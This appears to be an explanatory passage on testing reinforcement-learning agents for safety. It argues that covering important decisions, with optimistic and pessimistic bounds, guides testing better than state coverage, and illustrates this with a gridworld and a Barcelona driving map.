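Without clustering, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the model gives a slip a probability of 10% and the real probability is 20%, the proof does not apply to the real ice. The method also needs a finite set of states and a deterministic policy, so it cannot be applied directly to CARLA or BipedalWalker.

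### Covering decisions or covering states

In the gridworld, 33 lookups covered only 17% of the states but were enough to decide every state. A tester who looked up the other 83% instead would have had much higher coverage and could still have missed every decision that mattered.

The difference from state coverage is clearest in a variant of the method that tests performance. An agent had to reach the Sagrada Família on a small map of Barcelona without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The method concentrated on the crossings, since the agent has almost nothing to decide along a one-way street. It found several crossings where the agent took a wrong turn and could no longer arrive in time. A measure of state coverage would count a square in the middle of a street as much as a crossing.

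The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates is also a better guide to when to stop testing than the percentage of cells visited, because it shows how much the untested decisions could still change the result. The percentage also depends on how the tester draws the grid. If the gap at the starting state is 0.02, the untested decisions can change the agent's chance of staying safe from there by at most two percentage points.

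But the ranking ignores how often the agent reaches each state, so the tester may examine dangerous states that the agent never reaches from its usual start. Neither the number of failing states nor the number of failures found by a search is a failure rate. If the model is right, however, the two estimates at the starting state also bound the probability of a violation in use.

Without a model, a tester can still look for important decisions by recording where the depth-first search had to turn back. If the agent passes at 28 of 30 such places, the tester knows of two weaknesses. But the 30 are only the places that one search found, so the tester can't infer what percentage of all important decisions the agent would pass.
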